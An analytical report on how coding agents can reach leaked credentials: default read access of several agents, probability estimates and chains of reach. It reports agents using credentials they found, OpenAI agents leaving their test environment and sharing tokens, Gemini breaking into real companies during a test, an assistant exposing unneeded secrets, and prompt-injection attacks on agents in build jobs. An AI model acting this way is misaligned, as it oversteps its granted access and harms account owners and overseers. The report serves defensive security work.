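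Making the repository private again didn't stop anyone who had already copied the key from using it. In Codatus's test, 38 of the 139 uses came after that. GitHub's scanner reported all the keys to AWS, which restricted what they could do, but only 4.5 to 9 hours after the exposure.

How soon someone tries a leaked key depends heavily on the platform. Truffle Security planted canary keys in one public repository each on GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. The GitHub key received 43 attempts in the first hour and the GitLab key two, while nobody tried the Bitbucket key in 48 hours. One repository per platform is a tiny sample, and some scanners recognise canary keys and avoid them. But the company plausibly explains the difference by how easily scanners can find new commits. GitHub publishes a live stream of them that anyone can follow, whereas Bitbucket offers no way to list recently changed repositories.

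The newest experiment, described in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026), used decoy web servers instead of repositories. The servers offered visitors an `.env` file with canary AWS keys. On 29 August 2026, a machine in Tokyo collected 17 sets of keys and within ten seconds was using them to call the cheapest text model on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. The keys' permissions blocked all 19 calls. A machine in Brussels did the same on 3 September, again after ten seconds. An attacker who has found a key can therefore use it almost at once. These times run from the theft of the key, while Codatus measured from publication, so they don't show that attackers find keys faster than they did in June.

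The author can't tell whether the thief wanted to resell the keys, use the models for free or find out what else the account could do. The program looked for more than AWS keys. Its list of files to try included the settings files of Claude, the code editor Cursor and the coding assistant Aider, as well as files that store OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

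## What credentials could a coding agent with read access see?

A coding agent may already be working in the folder that contains a leaked credential, whereas an outsider has to find the credential before using it.

A coding agent can access some credentials, such as a token for pushing changes to one repository, because someone decided the task needs them. It can access others, such as an old password in the Git history or a cloud key in the developer's home folder, only because nothing stops it from reading them. A company can usually list the credentials it has given an agent by looking at the agent's settings, but finding the others means searching every file and variable the agent can open. The number of these other credentials depends mainly on where the agent runs.

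### Hosted agents, laptops and runners

The table shows the default settings of GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The Copilot agent runs on GitHub's machines, and the other two can run on the provider's machines or on the user's own.

| Where it runs | Agent | What it can read by default | What the defaults hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's machine, one repository | Copilot cloud agent | The repository and any secrets set up for agents | Secrets for the repository's build jobs |
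| Provider's machine, one repository | Codex cloud | The repository | Configured secrets, after the setup phase |
| Provider's machine, one repository | Claude Code on the web | The repository | The user's real GitHub token |
| Developer's laptop | Claude Code | The project, and other files through shell commands | Files outside the project, when it uses its own file tools and the user says no |
| Developer's laptop | Codex | Most files on the computer | Network access and writing outside the project, but not reading |
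| Runner | Codex or Claude Code | The code and variables that the job supplies | Whatever the author of the workflow leaves out |

Hosted agents get the fewest credentials. According to GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables*, Copilot cloud agent receives only the secrets entered for agents, which it gets as environment variables. It runs on GitHub Actions, as the repository's build jobs do, but doesn't receive their secrets. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* adds that the agent works in a sandbox with a firewall. However, an organisation can make an agent secret available to all its private repositories. Every agent session in those repositories then has the secret, whether or not the task needs it.

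Codex and Claude Code keep credentials away from the hosted agent in different ways. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, secrets in Codex cloud are available while the container installs the project's software, and the service removes them before the agent starts. According to Anthropic, the sandbox for Claude Code on the web contains only a limited credential, which a proxy outside the sandbox exchanges for the user's GitHub token. A company that runs Claude Code web sessions on its own machines has to arrange this protection itself.

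None of these measures removes credentials that developers have already committed. GitHub has Copilot cloud agent check for problems such as hardcoded credentials, but only in the code it writes. Read access can also include Git history and side branches. In a GitGuardian test described in Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), an agent found eight of nine planted credentials, including an AWS key that the next commit had deleted. An agent will see fewer credentials if a hosted service copies only the latest commit into the sandbox.

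On a laptop, the agent runs under the developer's account, and the default limits mostly restrict changes to files. In Manual mode, where the user approves actions one by one, Claude Code asks before using its own file tools to open a file outside the project. But it runs a set of read-only shell commands without asking, including `cat`, which prints a file, and Anthropic says these commands have broader read access. In auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the user, the file tools also read outside the project without asking.

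Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands is off by default. Even when it is on, commands can read the whole computer except certain blocked folders. Anthropic warns that the readable files include credential files, and that users have to name each file or variable to block because there is no built-in list of credentials. The sandbox also doesn't cover the agent's file tools or the local MCP servers it starts. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns staff and students that the tool has no file restrictions when first installed and can reach authentication keys.

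Codex's local sandbox is on by default, but it limits writing and network access rather than reading. *Introduction and Control Model*, in Duke University's Codex guide, reports that as of April 2026 Codex could read almost anything on the computer however it was configured, although OpenAI's documentation claimed users could restrict this. That test may be out of date, because OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta, with rules that can block access to `.env` files or `~/.ssh`, the folder that holds login keys. Users still have to write the rules, and a mode called "read-only" stops Codex from changing files but not from reading passwords.

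GitGuardian (2026) names predictable places where a coding agent could find credentials: `.env` files, the `~/.aws` folder, the shell's history of typed commands, and MCP configuration files. Programs that the agent starts can also inherit credentials that aren't in any project file. In June 2026, Wiz disclosed a flaw in Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. Opening a malicious repository could launch a program without the user's consent, and that program would have the developer's AWS keys and session tokens. Amazon has fixed the flaw.

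In a runner, whoever writes the workflow largely decides what the agent can see. A workflow can pass a secret to a single step or to the whole job, and if it goes to the whole job, the agent receives it. Nobody is there to refuse a request to read a file. OpenAI documents a mode for these jobs in which Codex can only read files and never asks for approval, and Claude Code doesn't ask whether the user trusts the project when it runs non-interactively. Ganesan describes a 2026 attack called Comment and Control, in which text in a pull request's title led several coding agents in build jobs to reveal the repositories' secrets. Those secrets were in the agents' environment whether or not the agents needed them.

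### The chance of having a credential within reach

Suppose that GitGuardian's rate for internal repositories, 32.2% with at least one hardcoded credential, applies to the code an agent works on. A hosted agent with access to one repository then has a 32% chance of having a credential within reach. A developer's laptop usually has clones of several repositories. For *n* of them, the chance that at least one contains a credential is

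1 − (1 − 0.322)ⁿ

This gives 86% for five repositories and 98% for ten.

Many of those credentials no longer work. GitGuardian found that 12% of the credentials on exposed GitLab servers were live. If each affected repository holds one credential, and 12% of them work, the number of live credentials per repository is

0.322 × 0.12 ≈ 0.039

or about one for every 26 repositories. The chance of at least one live credential is then 4% for one repository, 33% for ten and 86% for fifty.

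The result depends heavily on which repositories the developer has. The table repeats the calculation with other rates from earlier measurements. The last row replaces the 12% with a direct count from Marshall's scan of public GitLab.

| Source of the rate | Live credentials per repository | Chance with 10 repositories | Chance with 50 repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal repositories, 32.2% affected | 0.039 | 33% | 86% |
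| Exposed GitLab servers, 12% affected | 0.014 | 14% | 52% |
| Public GitHub repositories, 5.6% affected | 0.007 | 7% | 29% |
| Public GitLab, live credentials counted directly | 0.003 | 3% | 14% |

For a developer who works only on public code, the chance with ten repositories is therefore about 3% to 7%. The direct count is less than half the calculated rate for public GitHub, perhaps because Marshall's scanner could confirm only the credential types it had tests for.

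The formula treats repositories as independent, which makes the chances too high. Repositories in the same company share developers, templates and rules, so if one contains a credential, the others are more likely to as well. If half of all companies had credentials in 60% of their repositories and the other half in 4.4%, the average would still be 32.2%. But the chance of finding a credential in a developer's ten repositories would be almost 100% in the first group and 36% in the second, which averages to 68%, not the 98% the formula gives. Copies of one credential in several repositories have a similar effect, since extra copies give the agent nothing new.

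Assuming one credential per affected repository makes the estimated chances too low. The 57,000 credentials on the GitLab servers were in about 8,000 repositories, an average of seven each. If each of the seven had an independent 12% chance of being live, about 59% of affected repositories would contain a live credential, and the chance that at least one of ten internal repositories contains one would rise from 33% to 88%. These figures are probably too high, because a few repositories with hundreds of credentials each can raise the average to seven, and credentials in the same old project may have expired together.

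The 12% live rate could be too low or too high. GitGuardian tested from outside, so it missed database passwords that work only on a company's internal network, where an agent on a company laptop or runner may be. But the 32.2% comes from companies that pay for scanning. These companies may revoke more of the credentials they find than the owners of servers left open by mistake do, which would put the companies' live rate below 12%.

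A reasonable central estimate is that an agent with read access to ten internal repositories has a one-in-three chance of being able to read a live credential, but the data would also fit anything from about one in seven to nearly nine in ten. The chance that it actually reads one is lower, because an agent fixing a bug may open a dozen files and never look at the history. Many live credentials also give access only to something unimportant.

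The estimate covers only what developers have put in repositories, but a laptop also holds the developer's own logins. The 2025 attacks on developers' machines and runners yielded about one live credential per machine in the s1ngularity data, where most victims used macOS. They yielded about 0.5 per machine in Shai-Hulud 2, where most of the machines were runners or other servers. At 0.039 live credentials per internal repository, an agent would need access to about 26 repositories to expect one, or about 13 to expect 0.5. For a developer with ten clones, the machine is therefore probably the larger source.

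Many of the live credentials in both attacks were GitHub tokens, which developers keep on their machines on purpose and which an agent may need to push code. On a laptop, it is often unclear whether the developer gave the agent the token or just left it where the agent could read it. The Shai-Hulud 2 average combines runners and laptops, so it doesn't show how many credentials a typical runner holds. The credentials on a runner may also change with every job.

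### When reading is already a disclosure

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case found by NordLayer, a network security vendor, in which a quality-assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a GitLab access token in an environment configuration file. The same file contained production passwords, a token for the company's human-resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read and exposed these other credentials, though it did not use them.

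The assistant needed one line of a file containing passwords, but it read the whole file in ten separate sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an outside AI service. When it later encountered a fresh copy of the project without the file, it printed all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. The assistant told the engineer only after that that it had leaked secrets, and it recommended replacing them.

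NordLayer has a commercial interest in such stories, and TechRadar doesn't name the company where this happened or report that anyone misused the credentials. One case can't show how often this happens. But the assistant's behavior was ordinary. Someone had deliberately given it a token in a file that there were many reasons not to open, and printing a file is the most obvious way to read one line of it.

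The model behind a coding agent usually runs on the provider's servers. When the agent prints a file, the software around the model adds the output to the context, the text that the model receives with each request. The file's contents then leave the computer with the next request, and usually with every later request in the session. Blocking network access for the agent's commands, as Codex does by default, doesn't prevent this, because those commands don't send the requests to the model. If the assistant had instead run a script that passed the token to GitLab without displaying it, the model would not have received the other passwords.

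Once a credential is in the agent's context, it can spread to places not designed for storing secrets. Kenney and colleagues list conversation history, execution logs, the agent's long-term memory, generated code and error messages. Deleting the original file doesn't remove these copies, and finding them all later is hard.

Programs can also disclose a credential that the agent never tried to read. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* examines 17,022 skills from a public marketplace, some of which the researchers ran in sandboxes with fake credentials. It reports credential leaks in 520 of the 17,022 skills (3.1%), including 83 malicious ones. The other 437 leaked credentials because of developer mistakes. Of the 1,371 problems in those skills, 1,007 (73.5%) came from debugging lines that print a value to the screen, which also puts it in the model's context.

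The files that tell an agent how to work on a project can also contain credentials, and agents routinely read them. Radware searched public copies of these files and reports in *The New .env* that, in the six most affected types, between 0.11% and 0.69% contained a likely credential. Of 29,609 files named `GEMINI.md`, for Google's coding agent, 142 contained a likely credential, but Radware confirmed only 62 of these. Google API keys were the most common, and some of those may give little access. These rates are far below the 5.6% for public repositories, but a credential in an instruction file reaches the model in nearly every session, whereas one in an old commit reaches it only if the agent looks there.

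Transcripts and logs keep further copies of credentials. GitHub masks secret values in Copilot cloud agent's session logs, but presumably only those it knows about, not a password the agent finds in a file. Codex can send session records to a company's own monitoring system. This is off by default, and when a company turns it on, Codex leaves out the text of the user's prompts by default but includes a snippet of each tool's output, which could contain a credential. Claude Code's Remote Control feature lets a user follow a laptop session from another device, and Anthropic stores the session's transcript on its servers while the feature is connected.

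Developers sometimes publish the copies of credentials that agents make. Cybernews reports that Apiiro found credentials in material that developers had committed to GitHub, including saved approvals in Claude Code's settings files, chat transcripts, agents' memory files, and handoff and deployment notes. In these cases, a password that had been only on a laptop became public because an agent wrote it down.

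The risk of sending a credential to a model provider depends on the provider and the contract. A company that lets an agent send its source code to Anthropic or OpenAI has already accepted that the provider will hold confidential material, though it probably didn't mean to include the password for its production database. Anthropic says it limits how long it keeps sensitive information. Sending a key to a provider exposes it much less than putting it in a public repository, where outsiders can try it within minutes. But credentials held by an AI company can still be exposed through no mistake of the user's. In June 2024, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to secrets stored for hosted apps and advised users to replace them. Kenney and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that every secret was stolen, and that no model revealed any of them.

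## How far can one found credential extend access?

A password for an empty test database and a key to a company's whole cloud account each count as one live credential. How much each one adds to an agent's access depends on its scope and on whether the systems it opens contain more credentials.

### How much leaked credentials permit

Hush Security, an identity-security company, analysed about 82,000 configuration files for coding agents from public GitHub repositories. According to Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files*, developers had written the credential directly into the file in 12% of the places where one can be supplied. Of the credentials whose scope Hush could classify, 53% gave access to a whole organisation, account, workspace or database. Of the credentials with a defined expiry policy, 80% don't expire by default.

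Hush didn't try any of the credentials, so it must have judged their scope by type. A database connection string probably counts as database-wide even if its login can read only one table, which would make the 53% too high. The category also ranges from credentials that give an agent access to one more small database to organisation-wide ones that may add hundreds of systems.

Hush also reports that 24% of all the hardcoded credentials were of types that are both broad and non-expiring. This figure is more useful because it covers the whole set. Of these credentials, 55% had no recognisable provider format, so their scope is hard to judge. If the 53% broad share applies only to the other 45%, broad credentials also make up about 24% of the total, and nearly all of them must be non-expiring.

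Tokens for code-hosting services matter most for extending an agent's access, because the code they open may contain more credentials. In GitGuardian's 2025 report, 96% of the leaked GitHub tokens could modify repositories, and 95% had full repository access. Among the GitLab API keys, 58% had full access and 41% could only read. These figures don't show how many repositories a token opens, which depends on its owner. A student's token might open three homework projects, while a lead engineer's token with the same permissions might open most of a company's code.

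GitHub's fine-grained tokens let the owner choose which repositories a token can access, but few developers seem to use them. Of the 1,071 live GitHub tokens stolen in the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, GitGuardian identified only 104 as fine-grained. Of the rest, 581 were ordinary personal tokens and 386 were tokens that apps had received when a user signed in.

GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of live credentials are low-impact, but its risk model is about harm, so the estimate doesn't show how many of the other 90% give access to another system. Someone can do great harm with a credential that opens only one system. For example, someone with the password to a customer database can copy every customer's address, but the addresses won't contain another password.

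Owners can also misjudge how much access a credential gives. In a case that became public in 2023, Microsoft's AI researchers had put a file-sharing token on GitHub, but they had misconfigured it, so it gave access to an entire storage account. Cyber Security News' *Microsoft AI Researchers Leaked 38TB of Secrets, Private Keys, & Passwords* lists computer backups, passwords, keys and over 30,000 internal messages among the contents.

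The UK's Planning Inspectorate made a similar mistake with a login for one of its programs, which was in public code for 18 months. The security company ControlPlane found that the login gave read and write access to the organisation's whole Microsoft 365 system, including employees' private file storage. According to ITPro's *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*, ControlPlane concluded that the program needed much less access. The Inspectorate says it fixed the problem within 20 minutes of the report and that nobody had stolen any data.

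### Which system does a password open?

Someone who finds a password also needs to know where to use it. Scanners usually report the password but not the system it opens. *AssetHarvester* describes a tool that pairs each database password with the address of its database. Without the address, it is easy to misjudge how much a password matters. In one project, "123456" looked like a dummy but protected a customer database at a public internet address. In another, "332315Yuan@" looked real but opened a test database on the developer's own computer.

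To test the tool, the researchers took 2,114 database credentials from the Python projects in SecretBench and searched the code by hand for the matching addresses. They found addresses for 1,791 credentials and removed the other 323 (15%) from the test. They also asked 100 developers whether the credentials and addresses were paired correctly, and all 27 who replied said they were.

In a random sample of 100 pairs of database passwords and addresses, the two were in the same string in 54 pairs, on the same line in 20, elsewhere in the same file in 19, and in separate files in seven. An agent that prints a file containing a database password will therefore usually see the address as well, if the address is in the project.

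The tool uses patterns to find connection strings, which contain both the password and the database address. When the two are separate, it traces values through the program to see which password and address the code uses together, and it falls back on quicker rules of thumb. It reached 97% precision and 90% recall on a test set that the researchers built themselves and that covers only four kinds of database. The tracing made no false pairings. The tool identifies the database but not what the login may do there or whether the database contains further credentials.

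### How old Google keys gained access to Gemini

A credential's scope can also grow after it leaks, as Truffle Security has described with Google API keys. Each key belongs to a Google Cloud project and, unless the owner restricts it, works with every compatible service switched on in that project. Google used to tell developers that keys for services such as Maps weren't secret, so many put them in web pages. If a colleague later switched on Gemini in the same project, the old Maps key worked for Gemini too, and strangers could run up charges with it.

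It is unclear how many of the 69,041 live Gemini keys in Truffle Security's GitHub scan gained Gemini access only after they were created. The median leak date was February 2025, according to Cybernews, and Google had opened the Gemini API in December 2023. At least half of the keys therefore leaked when Gemini already existed, and many of those developers may have wanted to use it. The older keys are more likely to have gained access later. Either way, a company that once listed its keys and marked the Maps ones as harmless would need to check them again whenever somebody switches on a new service.

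### From a grant to its reach

One credential can lead to others. *AssetHarvester* mentions an attack on Uber in September 2022, in which someone used hardcoded credentials from a script to take over accounts for the company's internal tools. To work out how far this could go for a coding agent, start with everything that somebody has deliberately given it, and call this set *A*₀. Find the live credentials that the agent can read there, add every system they open, and repeat the search in the larger set:

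*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ ∪ *O*(*C*(*A*ₙ))

Here *C* gives the live credentials readable in a set of systems, *O* gives the systems those credentials open, and ∪ combines two sets. The process ends when a round adds nothing new, and the set at that point is the agent's reach.

Suppose a furniture company called Larkfield asks a coding agent to fix a bug in its online shop. The agent gets read access to two repositories, "shop" and "settings".

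| Round | Newly opened | Live credentials readable there |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The repositories "shop" and "settings" | In "settings", a password for a test database and a build bot's token |
| 1 | The test database and the repositories "stock", "payslips" and "deploy" | In "deploy", a key to the backup store |
| 2 | The backup store | In an old backup, a login for the customer database |
| 3 | The customer database | None |

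Larkfield gave the agent access to two systems, but it can reach eight by using the two credentials in "settings". The database password gives access to one more system and no others, while the bot's token leads to the other five.

Reach is an upper limit on what the agent accesses, because the agent may fix the fault without opening "settings". Reach also depends on where the agent runs. If the customer database accepts connections only from Larkfield's office network, an agent on an office laptop can reach it, but one on a provider's machine cannot.

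A credential that can change code extends access further than one that can only read it. Suppose the bot's token lets its holder edit "deploy". The holder could add a step that copies the credentials Larkfield supplies to its build jobs, even though those credentials don't appear in the code. In GitGuardian's 2025 report, 96% of the leaked GitHub tokens could change repositories, so an estimate of reach based only on read access will often be too low.

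### When does a chain keep growing?

The chain at Larkfield ends after three rounds. Whether a chain ends early depends on how many new live credentials each credential leads to. The number found per round tends to grow if that average is above one and shrink if it is below one. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning to judge whether an infection will spread.

If credentials lead to others only through repositories, a chain sustains itself when

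live credentials per repository × new repositories per credential > 1

At the estimated 0.039 live credentials per internal repository, a credential has to open more than about 26 new repositories on average to lead to more than one other live credential. This threshold depends on the estimate, which assumes one credential in each affected repository. If each had seven, as on the GitLab servers that GitGuardian found open, four new repositories would be enough. At the rate Marshall measured on public GitLab, it would take about 330.

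Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee that a chain continues. If repositories were independent, a token that opened exactly 26 of them would still lead to no live credential about 36% of the time.

Most credentials don't open any repositories, so they don't come near the threshold. In Truffle Security's scan of public code, live database logins outnumbered live GitHub tokens by about 250 to one. On the GitLab servers that GitGuardian found open, only about 19 of some 6,800 live credentials (0.3%) were for code-hosting and similar services. If only those 19 opened repositories, they would have to open more than 9,000 new ones each to bring the average across all 6,800 up to the threshold of 26.

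Few companies have that many repositories. Two tokens from the same company also tend to open the same repositories, so the second adds little access. A chain of credentials found only in code will therefore nearly always stop after a round or two.

A single broad token can still add a lot of access in one round. One that opens 300 internal repositories would give its holder about 12 live credentials. At the 0.3% rate, the chance that any of the 12 is another code-hosting token is only about 3%, so the chain would probably be short. An agent on a developer's laptop is much more likely to start with a code-hosting token than an agent that finds its first credential in code. GitHub tokens made up 28% of the live credentials from the Shai-Hulud 2 machines.

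Systems built to store credentials are also better places to find them than repositories. A key vault or an AI gateway, which passes requests to several model providers, may contain dozens. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw in Smithery, a service that hosts MCP servers, and it exposed a token with far too many permissions. The token let them run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and gave access to the keys of thousands of customers. A chain that reaches such a system can pass the threshold without opening any repositories.

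A credential that can read a company's directory, which contains records of users and programs, may also lead to other credentials. Microsoft found more than 40,000 exposed credentials in the directories of 2,500 organisations, an average of 16 each. Even if only one in ten worked, reading a directory would yield more than one working credential on average. The average across all organisations may be lower if Microsoft counted only those with at least one exposed credential.

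Cloud credentials are more worrying than database passwords because a cloud account can include vaults, file stores and build systems. They also seem to be becoming more common. In an article for The Hacker News, GitGuardian reported that cloud credentials rose from just under 10% of the leaked credentials that still worked in 2023 to almost 16% in 2024, while database credentials fell from over 13% to less than 7%.

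### Home Depot and Red Hat

In early 2024, a GitHub token belonging to an employee of the US retailer Home Depot appeared online, probably by mistake. The security researcher Ben Zimmermann found that it let him read and change hundreds of the company's private repositories. The token also gave access to cloud infrastructure, development pipelines, and order and inventory systems, according to TechRadar's *Home Depot reportedly left internal systems at risk for over a year*. Home Depot ignored his warnings and revoked the token only in December 2025, after the news site TechCrunch asked about it.

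This token was far past the threshold of 26 repositories. At 0.039 live credentials per repository, 200 repositories would contain about eight. It isn't clear, though, whether the token was one very broad credential that the cloud and order systems accepted directly, or the start of a chain in which Zimmermann could have opened those systems with credentials from the code. Without a count of the credentials in the repositories, the case can't confirm the rate of 0.039 either.

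In the Red Hat case, the credentials led to systems outside the company. A group called Crimson Collective copied 570 gigabytes from the 28,000 repositories of Red Hat's consulting business in 2025, affecting about 800 customer organisations. GitGuardian says the stolen files included reports on customers' systems, with API keys, database logins and settings for connecting to their private networks. At a rate of 0.039 live credentials per repository, the repositories would hold about 1,100, or between one and two for each customer.

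Crimson Collective claimed that it had used the credentials to get into customers' systems. GitGuardian does not independently confirm this, and a criminal group has reason to exaggerate. But the claim is plausible, because a consultant's repositories contain credentials for many separate companies, and each credential can open different systems.

GitGuardian found the same weakness at other consultancies. Developers associated with 13 firms had leaked 1,834 credentials that GitGuardian rated as critical or highly sensitive, potentially affecting 1,203 customer companies. Five of the firms, probably large ones, accounted for 72% of these leaks.

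### An attacker's agent and a key vault

ARTEX, an open-source program for authorised security tests, was released in July 2026. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. Attackers were using it within weeks. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes how they searched GitHub for client secrets, the passwords that applications use to prove their identity.

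Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke*, a sponsored article by GitGuardian, describes an agent that found a client secret in public code and used it to log in to Microsoft's identity service as the application it belonged to. Five minutes after starting its search, the agent was copying data from the company's Azure Key Vault. Some of its first requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, but the agent corrected them without human help in about 28 seconds.

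The article attributes the case to ARTEX, but according to Cybersecurity360's *Artex*, Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general. The five-minute figure is a single observation, not an average, as Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes.

In the known chain, the client secret opened the application's account, and that account opened the vault. Access could then have spread much further, because every credential in the vault might have opened another system. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that attackers in this campaign took storage keys and keys for AI services as well as vault contents. How far they could go depended on the permissions each company had given its application. If the application in the five-minute case had lacked permission to read the vault, the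 chain would have stopped at the first credential.

A group that Microsoft calls Storm-3168 used the accounts of two programs to map a company's cloud systems, collect storage keys and delete most of the storage accounts it targeted. The accounts could do this because the company had given them broad roles, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities*. Locks on some resources prevented some of the damage. The client secret for one account had appeared in a public GitHub issue, but Microsoft couldn't confirm that the group had used it to get in.

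Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes a longer chain, in a case linked to the security company Barracuda. The chain began with an unused cloud key and led through several systems and tokens to about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours. The description is brief and omits what each credential opened, so it shows only that chains of several links happen.

An agent's speed doesn't change what it can access, but it leaves owners less time to revoke a credential before somebody uses it. Speed would hardly have mattered at Home Depot, where the token worked for well over a year.

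### Chains that spread by changing code

In mid-May 2026, attackers used credentials stolen from Microsoft's build jobs to publish malicious Python packages. Microsoft apparently didn't replace the credentials, and the same attackers then seem to have used them again to compromise 73 repositories, including 49 in Microsoft's Azure organisation on GitHub, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*.

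At the rate for public GitLab, the 73 repositories would contain about 0.2 live credentials. That rate is the better guide, even though 73 is well above the threshold of 26, because these organisations publish mostly open code, where live credentials are rarer. Through reading alone, the stolen credentials would have given almost no further access.

Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* describes malicious software that attackers added to code developers trusted. The software collected credentials from the developers' machines, then used the stolen accounts to publish more infected code.

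Whether this kind of attack keeps spreading depends on the average number of new machines reached per stolen account. The Shai-Hulud 2 machines had about 0.15 live GitHub tokens each, so if a worm needs such a token to continue, each token has to lead to about seven new machines. A popular package may run on thousands of machines, so write access to its repository can keep the worm spreading even if the repository contains no credentials. The real threshold is probably somewhat higher than seven, because many GitHub tokens can't change code that other people install, and because the attackers' method favoured machines with a working GitHub token.

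### Identity snowballs, ambient authority and confused deputies

Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, called this kind of growth an identity snowball attack. An attacker takes over one computer, uses the accounts of the people logged in there to attack other computers, and repeats the process from those. In an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines, their system let administrators cut by 96% the number of machines that could start a large attack. This supports the idea that reach depends on a few broad connections, like the bot's token at Larkfield.

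In a snowball attack, an attacker has to take over each computer in turn. Leaked credentials make this easier, because reading a file is enough. A coding agent can read so many files because it has what *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls ambient authority, which a program exercises without choosing it. When an agent opens a file on a laptop, the operating system checks only whether the user may open it. The agent doesn't have to specify which of the user's permissions it is relying on, or why the task needs that permission.

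A found credential differs from ambient authority because the agent has to choose to present it. Miller and colleagues favour systems in which a program receives a separate permission for each thing it may do, and a bearer credential resembles such a permission. But these permissions limit a program only if it can't pick up others, and everyone who can read a shared repository can get the passwords in it. On a laptop, the agent's ambient authority over files lets it find the credential, which then opens systems that the user may never have been allowed to use.

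A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler that had permission to write in a system folder so that it could record usage statistics. The folder also contained the billing records. A user who couldn't change those records named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

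A coding agent with a broad credential can be in the same position. If it reads a stranger's pull request, the text may lead it to do something the stranger couldn't do alone, as in the Comment and Control attack on agents in build jobs. The stranger gains more when the agent has broader access. The comparison doesn't hold when no outsider is involved. Hardy's compiler needed a user to name the billing file, but coding agents have sometimes used credentials that nobody had mentioned to them.

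## Do AI agents use credentials they come across?

An agent that can reach a live credential may do nothing with it. The agent first has to notice the credential, which means the string is in the model's context and the model recognises it as a login. It may then test whether the credential works, and finally use it to read or change something beyond its task. Testing and using overlap, because a test already logs in to somebody's account, even if it changes nothing. It matters which step a study measures, because agents seem to notice far more credentials than they use.

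### Noticing

The most direct evidence on whether agents notice credentials is GitGuardian's test, in which an agent found eight of nine credentials planted in a simulated GitHub repository. The agent ran on a version of ARTEX without a credential scanner. Some prompts told it to look for exposed credentials, and others only asked it to assess the repository's security. According to Help Net Security, the agent found the same eight in every run where it investigated, and it started searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt didn't mention credentials.

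GitGuardian concludes that the agent decided on its own that credentials were the most useful thing in the repository. That is a generous interpretation, because anyone asked to assess a repository's security would look for exposed passwords, and ARTEX exists to find ways into systems. GitGuardian's phrase "in every run where the agent investigated" also suggests that in some runs it didn't. The test is better evidence that agents need no special tools to find credentials. The agent used `git` and the text-search command `grep`, which developers use every day. Of the roughly 45 attack agents GitGuardian has catalogued, counting variants, only four include a credential scanner.

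Agents doing ordinary coding work can notice credentials without searching for them, as the assistant in the NordLayer case did when it printed a whole configuration file to get one token. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared four coding agents whose environment variables all contained API keys for OpenAI, Google, Groq and DeepSeek, left there by mistake. In one run, the agent OpenCode listed its environment and printed all four keys, though its task didn't require printing any of them. The experiment had 807 recorded steps, so this was rare. The agents had little chance to try the keys for other providers because the network let them contact only their own model's provider and a simulated service.

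An agent can also spread a credential that it notices. *SNARE* (2026) describes a data-migration task in which the working folder contained an `.envrc` file with production credentials. All four agent and model combinations shown in the example copied the credentials into new files, although they could have used environment variables. This does harm even without an unexpected login, because each new file contains hardcoded credentials that somebody could later commit.

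### Testing

In GitGuardian's test, the model declined to use the credentials it had found, so the experiment ended at the first step. But in the Azure intrusion that Microsoft reported, an attacker's agent logged in with a leaked client secret. One model's refusal is therefore weak evidence of what another model, or the same model with different instructions, would do.

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes several cases of agents using credentials they found. On 13 May 2026, during a training run, an agent couldn't find a protein database file it needed, so it used a Hugging Face user's token, which was already public, to look for it. On 26 May, other agents found six public tokens and used them in requests to create a repository on Hugging Face. By July, agents had left their test environment, and on 10 July one of them found 14 users' credentials in a public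 dataset. It confirmed that the accounts had write access to the platform and shared the credentials with other agents.

OpenAI says that between 10 and 13 July its agents used exposed credentials, together with software flaws, to extend their access to Hugging Face. Testing the credentials was a separate step from using them, and different agents could do each. Any agent that received the credentials could skip the first two steps.

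OpenAI had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validate key findings. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files. There is little doubt that the agents took and used credentials. The findings don't show how often agents use the credentials they come across, because they leave out any that agents saw and ignored.

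The 13 May case is the smallest but the most relevant to ordinary work. The agent was trying to finish a task that depended on a missing file, and nobody had asked it to break into anything. A coding agent that can't download a private package is in much the same position.

### Gemini's three companies

In May 2026, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies while the security company Irregular was testing the model's hacking skills. Irregular had told the model to get information from a fictional company, which happened to share its name with a real one. The test system was supposed to be cut off from the internet but wasn't.

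Accounts differ on how Gemini got in. In a statement quoted in Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*, Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the model had drawn on "public information" from the web and guessed logins to get into three sites, believing that the test covered them. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the incidents, says the model guessed a password in only one case. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* says that in the other two, Gemini searched the web for the company's name and used other companies' logins that it found in public repositories.

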